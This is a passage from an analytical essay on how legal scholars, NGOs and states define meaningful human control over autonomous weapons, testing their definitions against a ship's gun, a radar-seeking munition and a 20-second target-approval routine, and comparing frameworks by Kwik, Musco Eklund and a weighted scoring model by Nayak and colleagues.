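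Military lawyers reply that every attack has a gap between the decision and the strike. A cruise missile may fly for an hour or more. Courts and military manuals judge a commander by what she knew, or should have known, when she decided, and the law on proportionality concerns the harm she could expect, allowing for changes after launch. Suppose ambulances stop beside one of ten radars for six minutes in every hour. A munition that strikes a randomly chosen radar at a random moment has about a one per cent chance of striking while an ambulance is there. The commander can weigh that risk at launch as well as she could an hour later, provided that she knows about the ambulances.

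When she launches a weapon, a commander cannot weigh a later flood that drives 2,000 people onto the same hill, or a later ceasefire. Such changes become more likely the longer the weapon runs. Schmitt's approach can deal with this as well, because a commander who knows that her information will soon be worthless acts unreasonably if she launches a weapon that will run for a week. In *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's university, Cook turns the idea into a test with three factors: time, geography and discernment, which is roughly the weapon's ability to tell its targets from everything else.

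The lawyers and the ICRC agree on much of the substance. Neither would let a weapon with a broad target profile roam a city for a week. The ICRC would write the limits into a treaty so that nobody could argue them away under pressure. The lawyers would leave them to the commander's judgement, because an hour may be too long in a port and a week may be harmless in the deep ocean. Anyone who trusts commanders to judge this well, with honest lawyers advising them, will find the second approach more sensible. But it can be very hard to show afterwards that a commander's estimate was unreasonable.

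Surrender is a harder case for the military lawyers. Proportionality allows some expected harm to civilians, but no amount of military advantage permits an attack on a soldier who has surrendered. The lawyers can point to Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, which protects people whom the attacker recognises, or should in the circumstances recognise, as out of the fight. A pilot who bombs a barracks at night does not break this rule even if one soldier inside had decided to give up. Critics answer that an autonomous weapon may leave nobody in a position to recognise a surrender, so an army could escape the duty by removing the people who would have owed it.

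The duty to cancel an attack raises the same difficulty because it depends on what is feasible. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Homeland Security Newswire reports that it carried cameras and a computer chip but apparently no antenna, and that Ukrainian commanders concluded it had guided itself. If only the moment of the strike matters legally, whoever launched the drone is excused because nobody could have called it back. Under Schmitt's reasoning, the legal question would be whether it was reasonable to launch such a weapon near civilians. Under Corn's, the officials who approved a weapon without a communications link would also be held to account.

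## Three weapons judged under each definition

Writers on meaningful human control have mostly tested their definitions on examples of their own. Horowitz and Scharre started from weapons that armed forces already use without controversy, while Article 36 started from a machine that roams at will. Judging the same three weapons under every definition makes it easier to see where they part:

- **The ship's gun** fires by itself at incoming missiles, while a crew member watches and can stop it.
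- **The radar munition** searches a square of 20 km by 20 km for six hours and strikes any radar that matches its target profile. Nobody can contact it after launch. In the fourth hour, staff at a civilian airfield switch on a radar that happens to match.
- **The 20-second approval** is a routine in which software proposes targets and an operator approves or rejects each one in about 20 seconds.

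The gun corresponds to weapons in service, but the radar munition and the 20-second approval are hypothetical. Few of the writers have judged these exact weapons, so most of the verdicts are inferred from the wording of their definitions.

### The ship's gun

The gun's closest real counterpart is the American Phalanx, which warships carry as a last defence against missiles. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, list it with Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS as systems that defend places or vehicles with people in them. The ICRC reports that armed forces operate such close-in weapons under human supervision and that the user can cancel or suspend an attack. That power may be of little use, because a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its last three kilometres in ten seconds.

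Most of the definitions allow the gun anyway, because the crew makes the important decisions before any missile appears. For Article 36, the deciding factor is that the officer who switches the gun on knows what will trigger it and where. Boulanin and colleagues would allow it because they hold that tight limits on the weapon and its surroundings can make up for weak supervision. The ICRC can point out that a missile is a military objective by nature. Its rule on precautions doesn't exclude the gun either, because a slower weapon that left time to intervene would not stop the missile.

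The military lawyers also accept the gun. This is unsurprising, because Horowitz and Scharre derived their three components partly from such defences, and the American directive exempts supervised ones from its senior review. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition, the verdict depends on the tracking condition, which requires the gun to hold its fire if the approaching object is a friendly aircraft. A crew member who cannot react in ten seconds does not help it meet this condition.

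Sharkey rejects the gun because it attacks unless somebody vetoes it within a short time, which is his Level 4. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept the same level of control, but only as an exception to their default that a person chooses each target. Their later paper, *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), requires states to agree on each exception because they share the conviction that the lower level is enough. The gun therefore fails their definition until states list it as an exception. States would also have to explain how a crew member with ten seconds catches a failure, and the answer may be that the limits around the ship guard against failures more than the crew member does.

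Ekelhof's account does not settle whether the weapon is under meaningful human control. It focuses on whoever wrote the rules of engagement and authorised the crew to switch to automatic fire, but it sets no minimum for what those people must decide. UNIDIR's scenarios also leave the answer to each state.

Several verdicts become harder if the ship is in a port beside a city. The ICRC would confine autonomous weapons to situations where civilians and civilian objects are absent. Read literally, this rule would forbid the crew to switch the gun on. According to *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, 2024), the United States told the GGE in March 2023 that such a restriction could be "counterproductive from a humanitarian perspective". When an attack is heading for a populated area, an accurate autonomous weapon with a small payload may endanger civilians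 less than the alternatives.

For the gun, the American argument seems stronger, since a missile that gets through could kill far more people than the gun's own bullets. But the argument applies only to defence against weapons already in flight and does not support searching a city for targets. The ICRC could address it by adding an exception to its list of restrictions for defences that fire only at incoming munitions.

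### The radar munition

The closest evidence on the radar munition comes from a SIPRI exercise in Stockholm in January 2024, which Bruun describes. Twenty-two experts, most of them IHL lawyers, judged several imaginary loitering munitions. One searched 20 square kilometres for two hours, looked for enemy tanks and could not receive messages after launch. Most tolerated it as long as no civilians were present. Some would have limited it to large, stationary targets whose destruction brought a significant military advantage, and a few objected to attacking any vehicle with people inside.

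The same munition had much less support when its targets were pick-up trucks used for military purposes and civilians might be nearby. Every expert wanted considerably stricter controls, and more than half said autonomous weapons should never attack objects that become military only through their use.

The radar munition covers 20 times the area of the munition in the exercise, for three times as long. Its intended targets are more like tanks than pick-up trucks, because military radars are military objectives by nature. But its target profile also fits a civilian object, and the experts had the same worry about the trucks.

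The munition is working as designed when it strikes the airfield, because the civilian radar there matches its target profile. Many of the experts in Stockholm thought that 85% accuracy was too low for any use, and they broadly agreed that a weapon with 50% or less would probably be indiscriminate everywhere. But a munition could recognise matching radars perfectly and still hit the airfield. The relevant question is whether anybody knew that civilian radars could match the profile, and where those radars were.

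The ICRC, which addresses this point most directly, regards a launch as an indiscriminate attack if the user can reasonably expect civilian objects in the area to trigger strikes, or does not know which other objects could trigger them. Boulanin and colleagues reach a similar result. If a profile covers objects that both enemy forces and civilians use, they want users to keep every civilian example reliably out of the area, which nobody has done for 400 square kilometres. The launch also falls short of Article 36's elements, because the commander lacks accurate information about the weapon or its surroundings and has no means of intervening in time during a long operation.

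The case is harder for the military lawyers because the airfield's radar is silent at launch. An officer who surveyed the square by listening for signals would have missed it. Horowitz and Scharre's second component, on information, probably requires more than that when airfields appear on maps. Under Schmitt's approach, the verdict depends on what a reasonable commander would have checked. The commander should have found an airfield that had been there for years, but she would probably have broken no law if its staff had brought in a mobile radar that morning without telling anyone.

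The ICRC's position is closer to this than it looks, because the ICRC asks her to allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. Over six hours, she could expect something in a square of that size to change, even if she could not say what.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say the munition fails the tracking condition. The munition would strike the radar whether the radar was military or civilian, so it does not respond to the most important fact about its target. The attack could still meet the tracing condition, because the commander may have trained with the munition, known this weakness and accepted responsibility for it. It would then be easy to blame her, even though the attack was not under meaningful control.

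Sharkey, Amoroso and Tamburrini would reject the munition even if the airfield had stayed silent in the fourth hour, because nobody chooses the radar it strikes. In a 2019 paper, Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise the Dutch government's view that commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. They argue that planning can settle whether to bomb a known building but is of little help with targets that turn up during the mission. All of the radar munition's targets turn up during the mission.

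Ekelhof would look beyond the commander. An officer who deals with civil aviation may well know about the airfield, and before launch that knowledge could save it. After launch nobody can pass the knowledge to the munition, so everyone who shares control of the attack loses it at launch. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* would also count control by designers, and by a campaign planner who authorised strikes only in remote areas. For Boulanin and colleagues, such earlier control cannot replace judgement about the specific attack. The planner's condition would have protected the airfield only if somebody had noticed that this square was not remote.

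Engineers might try to solve this by training the software to tell the two kinds of radar apart. Bruun's experts considered a similar change to the tank-hunting munition, in which machine learning raised its accuracy from 85% to 95% but made it less predictable. About half rejected any use of machine learning, because users would understand less about how the munition worked. The others thought tighter limits on area and time could make up for this. A trained radar munition might therefore avoid hitting the airfield and still fall under the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons whose effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain.

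### The same munition in a smaller square

Now suppose the munition searches a 2 km by 2 km square for 30 minutes. The area is a hundredth as large and the search a twelfth as long, so area multiplied by time falls by a factor of 1,200. If a matching civilian radar came on at random about once in every six-hour search of the large square, one would come on about once in 1,200 searches of the small one. The commander can also learn much more about four square kilometres, because she can look at recent photographs of every building and see an antenna whether or not it is transmitting.

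Boulanin and colleagues would probably change their verdict. They accept that a weapon aimed at objects may need no supervision in some narrow circumstances, if limits on the weapon and its surroundings make the user certain enough that she is not endangering protected people or objects. Article 36 would probably change its verdict too, if the commander knew what the profile matched. Horowitz and Scharre's second component becomes easy to satisfy, and under Schmitt's approach even an unexpected civilian radar would be a small risk that the commander could reasonably take.

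The ICRC's verdict changes only if the square contains no civilians or civilian objects, which may be harder to establish than the absence of civilian radars. A farmhouse would rule out the launch. Because nobody can supervise the munition, it would also need a mechanism to destroy or disable it after the half hour.

The change is less obvious on the philosophers' account, because the munition has not become better at recognising a civilian radar. But the tracking condition also covers the people and procedures around the munition. If the commander would have cancelled the launch on finding a civilian antenna in the photographs, the whole system responds to that fact and would probably meet the condition. No such check was practicable for the large square.

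Sharkey's verdict stays the same because the munition still picks its own target. The verdict of Amoroso and Tamburrini's 2019 paper, which treats any weapon that selects and attacks without further human involvement as incompatible with meaningful control, also stays the same. Their exception for very narrow areas and times might still cover a half-hour search for one radar that the commander knows is there. Ekelhof's account still yields no verdict because it has no threshold, and the American directive still yields none because "appropriate" could describe either search.

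The smaller search protects civilians only if somebody judges each launch. A hundred small squares make up the large one, and 12 half-hours make up the six hours, so a commander could recreate the original search exactly by launching 1,200 munitions. Giving each launch 20 seconds of thought would take her six hours and 40 minutes, longer than the operation. This is a practical reason for Article 36's demand for a new legal judgement on each attack, and for the ICRC's limit on the number of strikes.

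### The 20-second approval

An operator who spends 20 seconds on each proposal reviews 180 an hour, or 1,440 in an eight-hour shift. The quality of those decisions depends largely on what happened before the proposal appeared. One operator may be checking that nothing has changed at a building that analysts and lawyers have studied for a week, while another may see only an outline on a screen and the software's recommendation to strike it.

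Several definitions give different results for the two operators. The first is much like Ekelhof's F-16 pilot, and Horowitz and Scharre would not object to this operator's role. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept the first operator's approval as an agreed exception. The second operator fails all these tests and closely resembles the person in Article 36's example who presses a button when a light comes on.

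Sharkey would reject both routines, because approval is his Level 3 and 20 seconds leaves too little time to deliberate.

The ICRC's proposed treaty gives no verdict, because the ICRC's paper excludes tools that only help people decide. The existing law that the ICRC describes still applies. It requires anyone who decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. Twenty seconds of checking may be all that is practicable when a missile launcher is about to fire. It is much harder to defend when the target is a house that will still be there the next day. Lawyers who follow Schmitt could agree, so under existing law the verdict on the same routine depends on how urgent the target is.

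Boulanin and colleagues go further than the ICRC by treating a system as autonomous if its operator only rubber-stamps targets, even when picking them from a list. All the limits on targets, area and duration would then apply, so adding an approval button would not exempt a weapon from them.

The tracking condition sets no minimum time, so an operator who takes 20 seconds could meet it or fail it. The result depends on whether her answers change when the facts do, which an army could measure. Trainers could hide 20 buildings they knew to be civilian among a day's proposals. If the operator approved 18 of them, her approval would add almost nothing to the software's judgement. If she rejected 19, the routine would be working much better than Sharkey expects. Evidence on hurried approval gives reason to expect the first result, but it comes from other systems.

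The tracing condition raises a separate difficulty, because the operator may not know why the software proposed a target. Bruun's experts split about evenly on a similar question about a munition whose makers had trained its target recognition. Half thought that investigating a violation and tracing it to a person required understanding how the algorithm had reached its result. The others thought that the law did not require such an explanation and that investigators could identify the people responsible without one.

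American officials object to reflexive approval, which counts against the second operator. But the directive sets no minimum time or knowledge, so a commander could call either routine appropriate.

### The verdicts side by side

In the table, the verdict before the arrow is for the large search and the one after it is for the small search.

| Definition | Main location of control | What the operator or commander must know | What the operator or commander must be able to do | Ship's gun | Radar munition | 20-second approval |
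|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Activation, for each attack | What triggers the weapon, and its surroundings | Judge each attack; intervene in a long one | Yes | No → yes, if she knows the square | No, if the prompt is all the operator has |
| Sharkey | Engagement | The target and its context when the attack starts | Deliberate; suspend or abort | No | No → no | No |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Engagement, with agreed exceptions | Enough to notice the weapon's errors | Choose the target | Only as an agreed exception | No → no (2019 paper) | Only as an agreed exception |
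| ICRC | Design and activation | The effects of every possible strike | Set limits; supervise and switch off where feasible | Yes, away from civilians | No → yes, if no civilians or civilian objects are present | None from its treaty; existing law applies |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Activation and engagement | The weapon's effects in that place, with reasonable certainty | Influence how the weapon functions in that attack | Yes, with strict limits | No → yes, if civilian objects are safe | No, if the operator rubber-stamps |
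| Ekelhof and UNIDIR | The whole chain of command | Their own part of the task | Carry out that part | No verdict | No verdict → no verdict | No verdict |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Any stage | What the system can do, and their own responsibility | Nothing at a fixed moment; the whole system must respond to reasons | Yes, if it spares friendly aircraft | No → yes, if checks would reveal civilian radars | Depends on whether the answers follow the facts |
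| Horowitz and Scharre | Activation, after testing and training | Enough about target, weapon and context to judge lawfulness | Make an informed, conscious decision | Yes | Probably no → probably yes | Depends on the operator's information |
| Schmitt | Activation | What a reasonable commander would find out | Decide what, where and when to attack | Yes | Depends on foresight → yes | Depends on what checking was feasible |
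| American directive | Development and activation | Not specified | Exercise "appropriate" judgement | Yes | No verdict → no verdict | No verdict |

### Disagreements about stage, threshold and wording

Changing the numbers in a case is a simple way to find out what two people disagree about. If one of them changes their mind when the search gets smaller, the disagreement was about a threshold. If no reduction would satisfy that person, they probably want control at another stage.

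Sharkey's verdict on the radar munition would stay the same however much its area or time of operation were reduced, because he wants a person to decide at engagement. The ICRC, Article 36, Boulanin and colleagues and the military lawyers can all accept a decision at activation for some weapons. More accurate sensors or better maps would not remove this disagreement, but it covers fewer weapons than the slogans suggest. Amoroso and Tamburrini share Sharkey's starting point but would let states make an exception for the ship's gun, so they differ from the ICRC mainly over weapons that search for targets.

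The experts in Stockholm also disagreed about the period between launch and strike. Many held that control requires the ability to cancel an attack until the last minute, and would make an exception only for targets such as a large military installation with no civilians nearby. Others considered supervision desirable but not legally required, and thought commanders need only remain able to exercise "situational judgement". The United States has taken a similar position. Such judgement could probably achieve little during the radar munition's six hours, when nobody can act on it.

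Those who accept activation mostly disagree about how large an area a weapon may search and for how long. They all agree that some searches are too large and others small enough, but none of them gives a limit in square kilometres or hours. The ICRC comes closest to a fixed rule by requiring that no civilians be present. Some of Bruun's experts would instead accept civilians nearby if the commander shortened the attack or if the target was valuable enough. The target's value matters for proportionality, which covers harm to bystanders, but it does not justify a weapon that mistakes the airfield's radar for a military one.

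Disagreements about thresholds can matter as much as disagreements about stage. Two governments might both promise to limit the area and duration of an attack, but only one might accept 400 square kilometres and six hours as a limit. The 20-second approval also raises mostly a disagreement about thresholds. With 20 minutes, a full file and the freedom to look for other targets, the operator would in effect be choosing the target, and much of Sharkey's objection to approval would disappear.

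Some disputes are about wording and disappear once people explain their terms. In Bruun's exercise, many experts said that autonomous weapons could operate among civilians only with real-time supervision and human intervention. Bruun notes that such a system would no longer be autonomous under the exercise's definition. The ICRC, by contrast, calls a supervised close-in gun autonomous. One expert could therefore reject "autonomous weapons" near civilians and another accept them, even though both had the same supervised weapon in mind. The Modern War Institute wants to count the control of designers and planners. This is also mostly a matter of wording if their control supplements the commander's judgement, but if it replaces that judgement, the disagreement is about the stage at which people must exercise control.

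The choice between "judgement" and "control" is harder to classify. It does not change the verdict on the ship's gun, because the crew exercises judgement when switching it on and some control while the gun is firing. The choice could change the verdict on the radar munition, because a careful launch might satisfy a rule that required only judgement.

Everyone agrees on what the operator does during the 20-second approval, but a treaty that covered only autonomous weapons would limit the weapon only if it counted as autonomous. If Boulanin and colleagues are right, inspectors would have to examine how operators spend their 20 seconds before they could tell which rules governed the weapon.

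## Whether the definitions share a common core

Applying every definition to the same weapons shows where the definitions differ, but the differences have two possible explanations. The definitions may all describe one idea and arrange its parts differently. Or they may be based on different reasons for wanting human control, in which case similar lists of conditions could require different things.

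Jonathan Kwik, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, defends the first explanation. In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, he argues that accounts that seem to contradict each other are consistent at a high enough level of abstraction. In a note, he also mentions the opposite explanation, which Thompson Chengeta proposed in 2016. Chengeta thought the parties might hold irreconcilable views about what should be done and would therefore keep postponing agreement on criteria, intentionally or not.

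### Comparing the documents

Kwik built on an earlier comparison. Musco Eklund (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a master's project at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, studied nine participants in the debate. She chose them to represent people who think existing law is enough, people who would accept some regulation and people who want a ban. Four were organisations, including the ICRC and Article 36, and the others were the United States, Russia, Sweden, the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. She went through what they had published up to November 2019, picked out everything about how people should control autonomy, and found seven recurring elements:

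- controlling the context in which the weapon operates;
- understanding the weapon;
- understanding its surroundings;
- predictability and reliability;
- human supervision and the ability to intervene;
- accountability;
- ethics and human dignity.

Musco Eklund then compared the four most detailed definitions in a table modelled on one that Ekelhof had published in 2019. They came from the ICRC, Article 36, the United States and the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a group of researchers. All four covered understanding the weapon, understanding the surroundings, predictability, and supervision or intervention. Each of the other three elements appeared in only two definitions. The gaps are weaker evidence than the matches because, as she warns, an author may have covered a missing element in another document. The ICRC has no entry for accountability, for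 example, although it had listed accountability in 2016.

A single row of a table like hers can cover quite different requirements. On intervention, iPRAW wanted people to be able to act "at any point in time", and the Non-Aligned Movement wanted direct control and supervision "at all times". The ICRC asked for sufficient time to intervene, and the United States asked for clear procedures for trained operators to switch functions on and off. Sweden objected to the strictest wording because armed forces already use weapons that nobody can call off.

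The definitions disagree, for example, about the sensor-fused artillery shell, whose submunitions find their own targets. The crew exercises all of its control before firing, by choosing the position, observing the weather and calculating the trajectory. Sweden thinks this weapon is under meaningful human control, but it is not under the Non-Aligned Movement's wording. Musco Eklund concluded that the concept was still too poorly defined to support regulation, though she thought the elements were a useful place to start.

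### Kwik's five elements

Kwik collected statements, reports and academic work published between 2013 and 2021 by states, international organisations, NGOs and individual authors. A source qualified if it claimed, even implicitly, that some condition would contribute to meaningful human control or be necessary for it. He gave every source equal weight, so a campaign leaflet counted for as much as a government's official position. He sorted the conditions into six of Musco Eklund's categories, then merged and divided them until he had five elements:

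1. **Awareness:** the person who decides to use the weapon understands the weapon, its surroundings and how the two will affect each other, including what the enemy may do to interfere.
2. **Weaponeering:** that person decides whether to use this weapon at all.
3. **Context control:** that person limits the weapon's settings, its area and running time, or the surroundings themselves. A live link to the weapon also belongs here.
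4. **Predictability:** that person can foresee what the weapon will do.
5. **Accountability:** somebody can fairly answer for the result.

His main addition was to connect the elements in order. Suppose a commander learns that a munition cannot tell a military radar from an airport's. She can reject the munition, or confine it to a district with no airport. Because she knows its weakness and has set its limits, she can predict what it will strike. If she launches it beside an airport anyway, she cannot plead ignorance, and her decision to launch is a clear cause of the harm. On this account, predictability and accountability result from doing the earlier steps properly. This helps explain why lists with different elements can describe much the same practice, since one author may list the steps and another the results.

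Kwik limited his framework to the period when armed forces plan and carry out an attack. He left out design, testing and purchase, though he accepts that people make decisive judgements at those stages. His framework also excludes the responsibility of the organisations that produce the weapons. He omitted human dignity, Musco Eklund's seventh element, because he sees it as a reason for wanting control rather than a form of it.

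### How far the method produces the agreement

Kwik's result is useful, but his method was bound to find a good deal of agreement. In the full study, he kept an element if some sources proposed it and the rest did not object. He demonstrates the method on three short lists by Article 36, the ICRC and the lawyer Thilo Marauhn, who reduced meaningful control to intent and knowledge of the consequences. Marauhn's list doesn't mention accountability, but Kwik sets this aside because he is working from what the lists have in common.

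Abstraction also removes the conditions that make some definitions strict. On predictability, Kwik cites, among other sources, a 2014 statement by the committee that Sharkey co-founded, which required people to be able to deliberate on the likely and accidental effects of an attack. Kwik treats this as support for being able to foresee effects, which a commander can do before launch. But Sharkey wants somebody to deliberate about a particular target when the attack starts.

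The comparisons are not independent either. Musco Eklund took the form of her table from Ekelhof, and Kwik took his first categories from Musco Eklund. Those proposing definitions had also borrowed from one another, as when the ICRC drew on Article 36's work. An element may therefore recur because it was copied, whether or not people had thought it through.

Kakko's *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept* (2022), written during an internship at the Finnish organisation SaferGlobe, is a review from outside this chain. Kakko asked what the word "meaningful" adds to "human control" and found four themes in the literature. In these texts, pressing a button is not enough. Software that nobody can explain calls for more control, as do uses in which a mistake would be worse. Some texts also allow use without human control as a last resort. The first three themes fit Kwik's framework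 reasonably well, but the fourth does not, because it concerns when people may do without control altogether.

Kakko also reproduces a list of the terms that delegates used at the GGE in 2018. The list has four verbs, such as "maintaining" and "ensuring", six qualifiers, such as "meaningful" and "sufficient", and eight nouns, from "participation" to "decision", which can be combined into 192 phrases. Kakko thinks the rival terms mean essentially the same thing because they all refer to the role of a person. That is fair for many of the qualifiers but goes too far for the nouns. For example, a sailor watching a ship's gun fire by itself provides human supervision, but no human makes a decision about each incoming missile.

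### What recurs and what does not

Despite these reservations, the definitions overlap considerably. Most authors want users to be able to foresee the weapon's effects, to understand the weapon and the place where it is used, and to have some means of limiting or stopping it. They also want somebody to be accountable afterwards. Governments write in similar terms. A British paper for the GGE in 2020, which Kwik quotes, recommended almost the same measures as Boulanin and colleagues did that year.

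Kwik's sources disagree about whether meaningful human control requires a live link with the weapon, the only element that some of them actively rejected. Several held that the law does not require it, but Chengeta insisted that people must take part in decisions in real time. Article 36 left the question open in 2017. Kwik kept the link in his framework but warned that opinions differ. A referee for *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* praised him for isolating "the relatively few real substantive controversies", but noted that he was very reluctant to give an opinion on them.

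These disagreements are few but important. A requirement that somebody be able to stop the weapon would bar armies from using the artillery submunitions, the CAPTOR mine and any munition that searches without a communications link. Authors also disagree about whether a person must choose each target, whether users must be able to explain the software's decisions, whether work done at the design stage counts as control, and whether dignity sets a separate limit.

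Accounts that share an element can also differ on its role. Kwik writes that commanders can make up for a poor understanding of a weapon by restricting it much more tightly. But he and Tom van Engers had argued in 2021 that software too opaque for its user to understand sufficiently cannot be used lawfully. Both positions include awareness as an element of control, but the first lets other safeguards compensate for a lack of it, at least up to a point, while the second makes it a minimum requirement.

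The list also changes with the law that applies. Musco Eklund examined the right to life under the European Convention on Human Rights, which matters when police or soldiers use force outside combat. She had to add elements including national regulations on the use of force, a judgement that force is absolutely necessary, and the ability to tell which body of law governs the situation.

### Asking experts to deliberate

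Documents show what institutions are willing to publish. In *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, Verdiesen and Dignum (2023) instead put the question to two panels of experts, each with a mix of people who worked on autonomous weapons in military operations, foreign policy, NGOs and industry.

The panels considered an armed aircraft that flies by itself and protects soldiers who are clearing explosives from a road. It can recognise faces, weapons and explosives, and has orders to avoid certain areas. Participants compared several ways of using it. In one, the aircraft is 99% confident that three people behind a rock belong to an opposing group and are aiming at the soldiers, and it asks the commander for permission to attack. In another, it attacks automatically. Participants could also answer that no option was acceptable. They ranked the options, discussed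 the values behind their choices and ranked them again.

The discussion changed some participants' minds, and two options swapped places in the second ranking, including one that let the weapon attack without human approval. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants across the panels most consistently chose human oversight or control, predictability and accountability. This is some support for a common core, because people from armed forces and NGOs chose values that also appear in Kwik's list.

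Verdiesen and Dignum's study was qualitative and used two panels, and they found that participants' technical or operational experience affected their answers. It is also easier to agree on values than on how to rank them. Two participants could both choose predictability and human control, but one might still prefer a very predictable unsupervised machine to a less predictable supervised one.

### Control for what purpose

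These differences in ranking may come from differences in what people want control to achieve. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argued in 2023 that people who call for meaningful human control of AI commonly fail to identify its purpose, and that they need to do so before deciding how institutions should provide it. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, write instead that the international community agrees on the goal but has not settled the mechanism. Yet their summary of work by the philosopher Scott Robbins ties the word "meaningful" to one particular goal, that people should be able to accept moral responsibility for what a machine does.

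The definitions suggest at least four purposes. Some authors want attacks to comply with the law, and others want someone who can be held responsible. Some want a person to decide the fate of people under attack. Others mainly want weapons that work reliably and don't hit the wrong thing.

These purposes can require different arrangements for the same weapon. Suppose a system guards a naval harbour and classifies approaching boats as hostile or harmless. It misclassifies 10 out of 1,000 boats. The navy adds an operator who can overrule it. She corrects 4 of the 10 mistakes but, because she is tired and mistrustful, introduces 9 new ones, so the total rises to 15.

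Someone who cares only about reliability should take away the operator's power to overrule the system and spend the money on better sensors. Someone who wants a person to be responsible has reason to keep her and to give her more time, better training and a record of why the system classified each boat as it did. Someone who wants respect for those attacked would also keep her, but only for boats with people on board. Someone who wants compliance with the law would compare the civilian harm each arrangement is likely to cause, and would still insist that somebody be able to cancel an attack on a boat that turns out to be civilian.

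Kakko uses a similar case to argue that a person should be involved so that someone is responsible. If a human and a machine each choose correctly 99 times out of 100, accuracy gives no reason to prefer the human, but only the human can answer for the error. That argument will not persuade someone who wants human control to prevent such errors.

In reply, Amoroso and Tamburrini ground human control in the law of war, responsibility and human dignity, and argue that all three point to the same duties for the people involved. A person who examines a target carefully can do all three jobs they describe at once. A better operator in the harbour could do the same. If training enabled her to correct 8 mistakes and introduce only 1, the total number of mistakes would fall to 3, and keeping her would serve all four purposes, at least for boats with people on board.

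Whether the purposes conflict therefore depends partly on how well people and machines perform. If the sensors became almost perfect, the reliability argument for having an operator would disappear, but the argument based on respect would remain.

The same difference helps explain the dispute over the live link. Kwik argues that responsibility does not depend on one, because a badly judged launch is enough to make a commander the cause of the harm. An author who mainly wants somebody to hold responsible can therefore give up the link, but one who wants to protect an ambulance that arrives after launch needs it.

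However, the authors cannot be sorted neatly by purpose, because most hold several purposes at once and seldom say which should take priority. Article 36, like Amoroso and Tamburrini, combines several, arguing both from the text of the law and from the moral character of judging civilian harm. Chengeta may therefore have overstated the disagreement when he called the views irreconcilable, since some of the differences could be priorities that nobody has had to state.

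### A shared list with different weights

Weapons reviewers can use a list without thresholds or priorities to decide what to investigate and to reject a weapon that does badly on every element. But the list doesn't settle whether to accept a weapon that does well on some elements and badly on others, as most of the disputed weapons do.

The scoring model by Nayak and colleagues makes the problem easy to see. They designed it for autonomous cyber weapons, which choose their own targets in computer networks. A reviewer gives the weapon a score from 0 to 1 on each of five questions: how well the state that uses it *understands* it, can *predict* what it will do, can *override* it, has *time* to intervene and can *audit* its actions afterwards. The total is a weighted sum:

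control score = 0.25 × understand + 0.25 × predict + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

Nayak and colleagues chose the weights as illustrations and found no published study that measured how much each question should count. They gave override the most weight because the European Union's AI Act and the ICRC both stress the ability to stop a system.

The weapon must also reach a threshold, which depends on two more numbers. One is the probability that the most civilian-looking of its possible targets is in fact civilian, here 0.85. The other is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm, which they set at 15 while admitting that no court has adopted that figure. The second number sets the standard for override, at 1 − 1/15, or about 0.933. With these weights the threshold is

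0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.933 = 0.595 + 0.280 = 0.875

Now take a weapon with full marks on everything except override, where it gets 0.60 because the command link may fail. Its score is 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.88, so it passes. If a reviewer thinks override deserves slightly more weight and reduces the other weights in proportion, the result changes:

| Weight on override | Weapon's score | Threshold | Result |
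|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.920 | 0.867 | Pass |
| 0.30 | 0.880 | 0.875 | Pass |
| 0.35 | 0.860 | 0.879 | Fail |

The verdict changes when the weight given to override crosses about 0.31. Two reviewers could agree on the five questions, every score and how to calculate the threshold, and still reach opposite verdicts because one gave override a weight of 0.30 and the other 0.35.

Under the same formula, a munition that nobody can recall would score zero on override. Even with full marks elsewhere and the same kind of target, it would pass only if the weight on override were below about 0.14. Sweden and the Non-Aligned Movement could both sign the list of questions and continue to disagree about such weapons.

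Because a high total can hide a serious weakness, Nayak and colleagues also require a weapon to reach a minimum on each question. The weapon in the table then fails whatever the weights, because 0.60 is below the required 0.933. This stops strengths from making up for weaknesses, but people who disagreed about the weights would now have to agree on five minimums. The minimums would also rule out what Boulanin and colleagues accept, which is letting strict limits on a weapon and its surroundings make up for weak supervision.

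The choice of weights matters much less at the extremes. Nayak and colleagues scored 11 known cyber operations, including the Stuxnet attack on Iranian centrifuges, between 0.19 and 0.66. Each fell below the minimum on all five questions, so no choice of weights could make any of them pass. The definitions of meaningful human control similarly agree in condemning the worst cases but disagree about those in the middle.

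For systems in the middle, even agreed weights may not settle whether a system passes. Nayak and colleagues described an imaginary defensive system with careful legal review, full logs and a stop button, and gave it 0.91, which passes. When three runs of a language model scored the same system from the same written criteria, they gave it between 0.80 and 0.82, which fails. The close agreement between the runs is weak evidence that human experts would agree, since copies of one model are likely to make similar judgements.

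The model has no question about dignity. A reviewer could add one, but that would not satisfy people who hold that a machine must never decide to kill a person, because for them no score on the other questions could make up for the missing human decision. Their view therefore cannot be expressed as a weight.

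## What states agreed in 2026, and what they said it meant

Governments also weigh the elements of control differently, but in 2026 those in the GGE had to produce a single text. Their three-year mandate was ending, and because the CCW decides by consensus, any one of them could have blocked the text. The report they adopted on the night of 4 September therefore contains only what no government present was determined to block. It is good evidence of how much common ground exists, but weaker evidence of what each government thinks the words mean, which several explained separately.

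### From "interaction" to "judgement and control"

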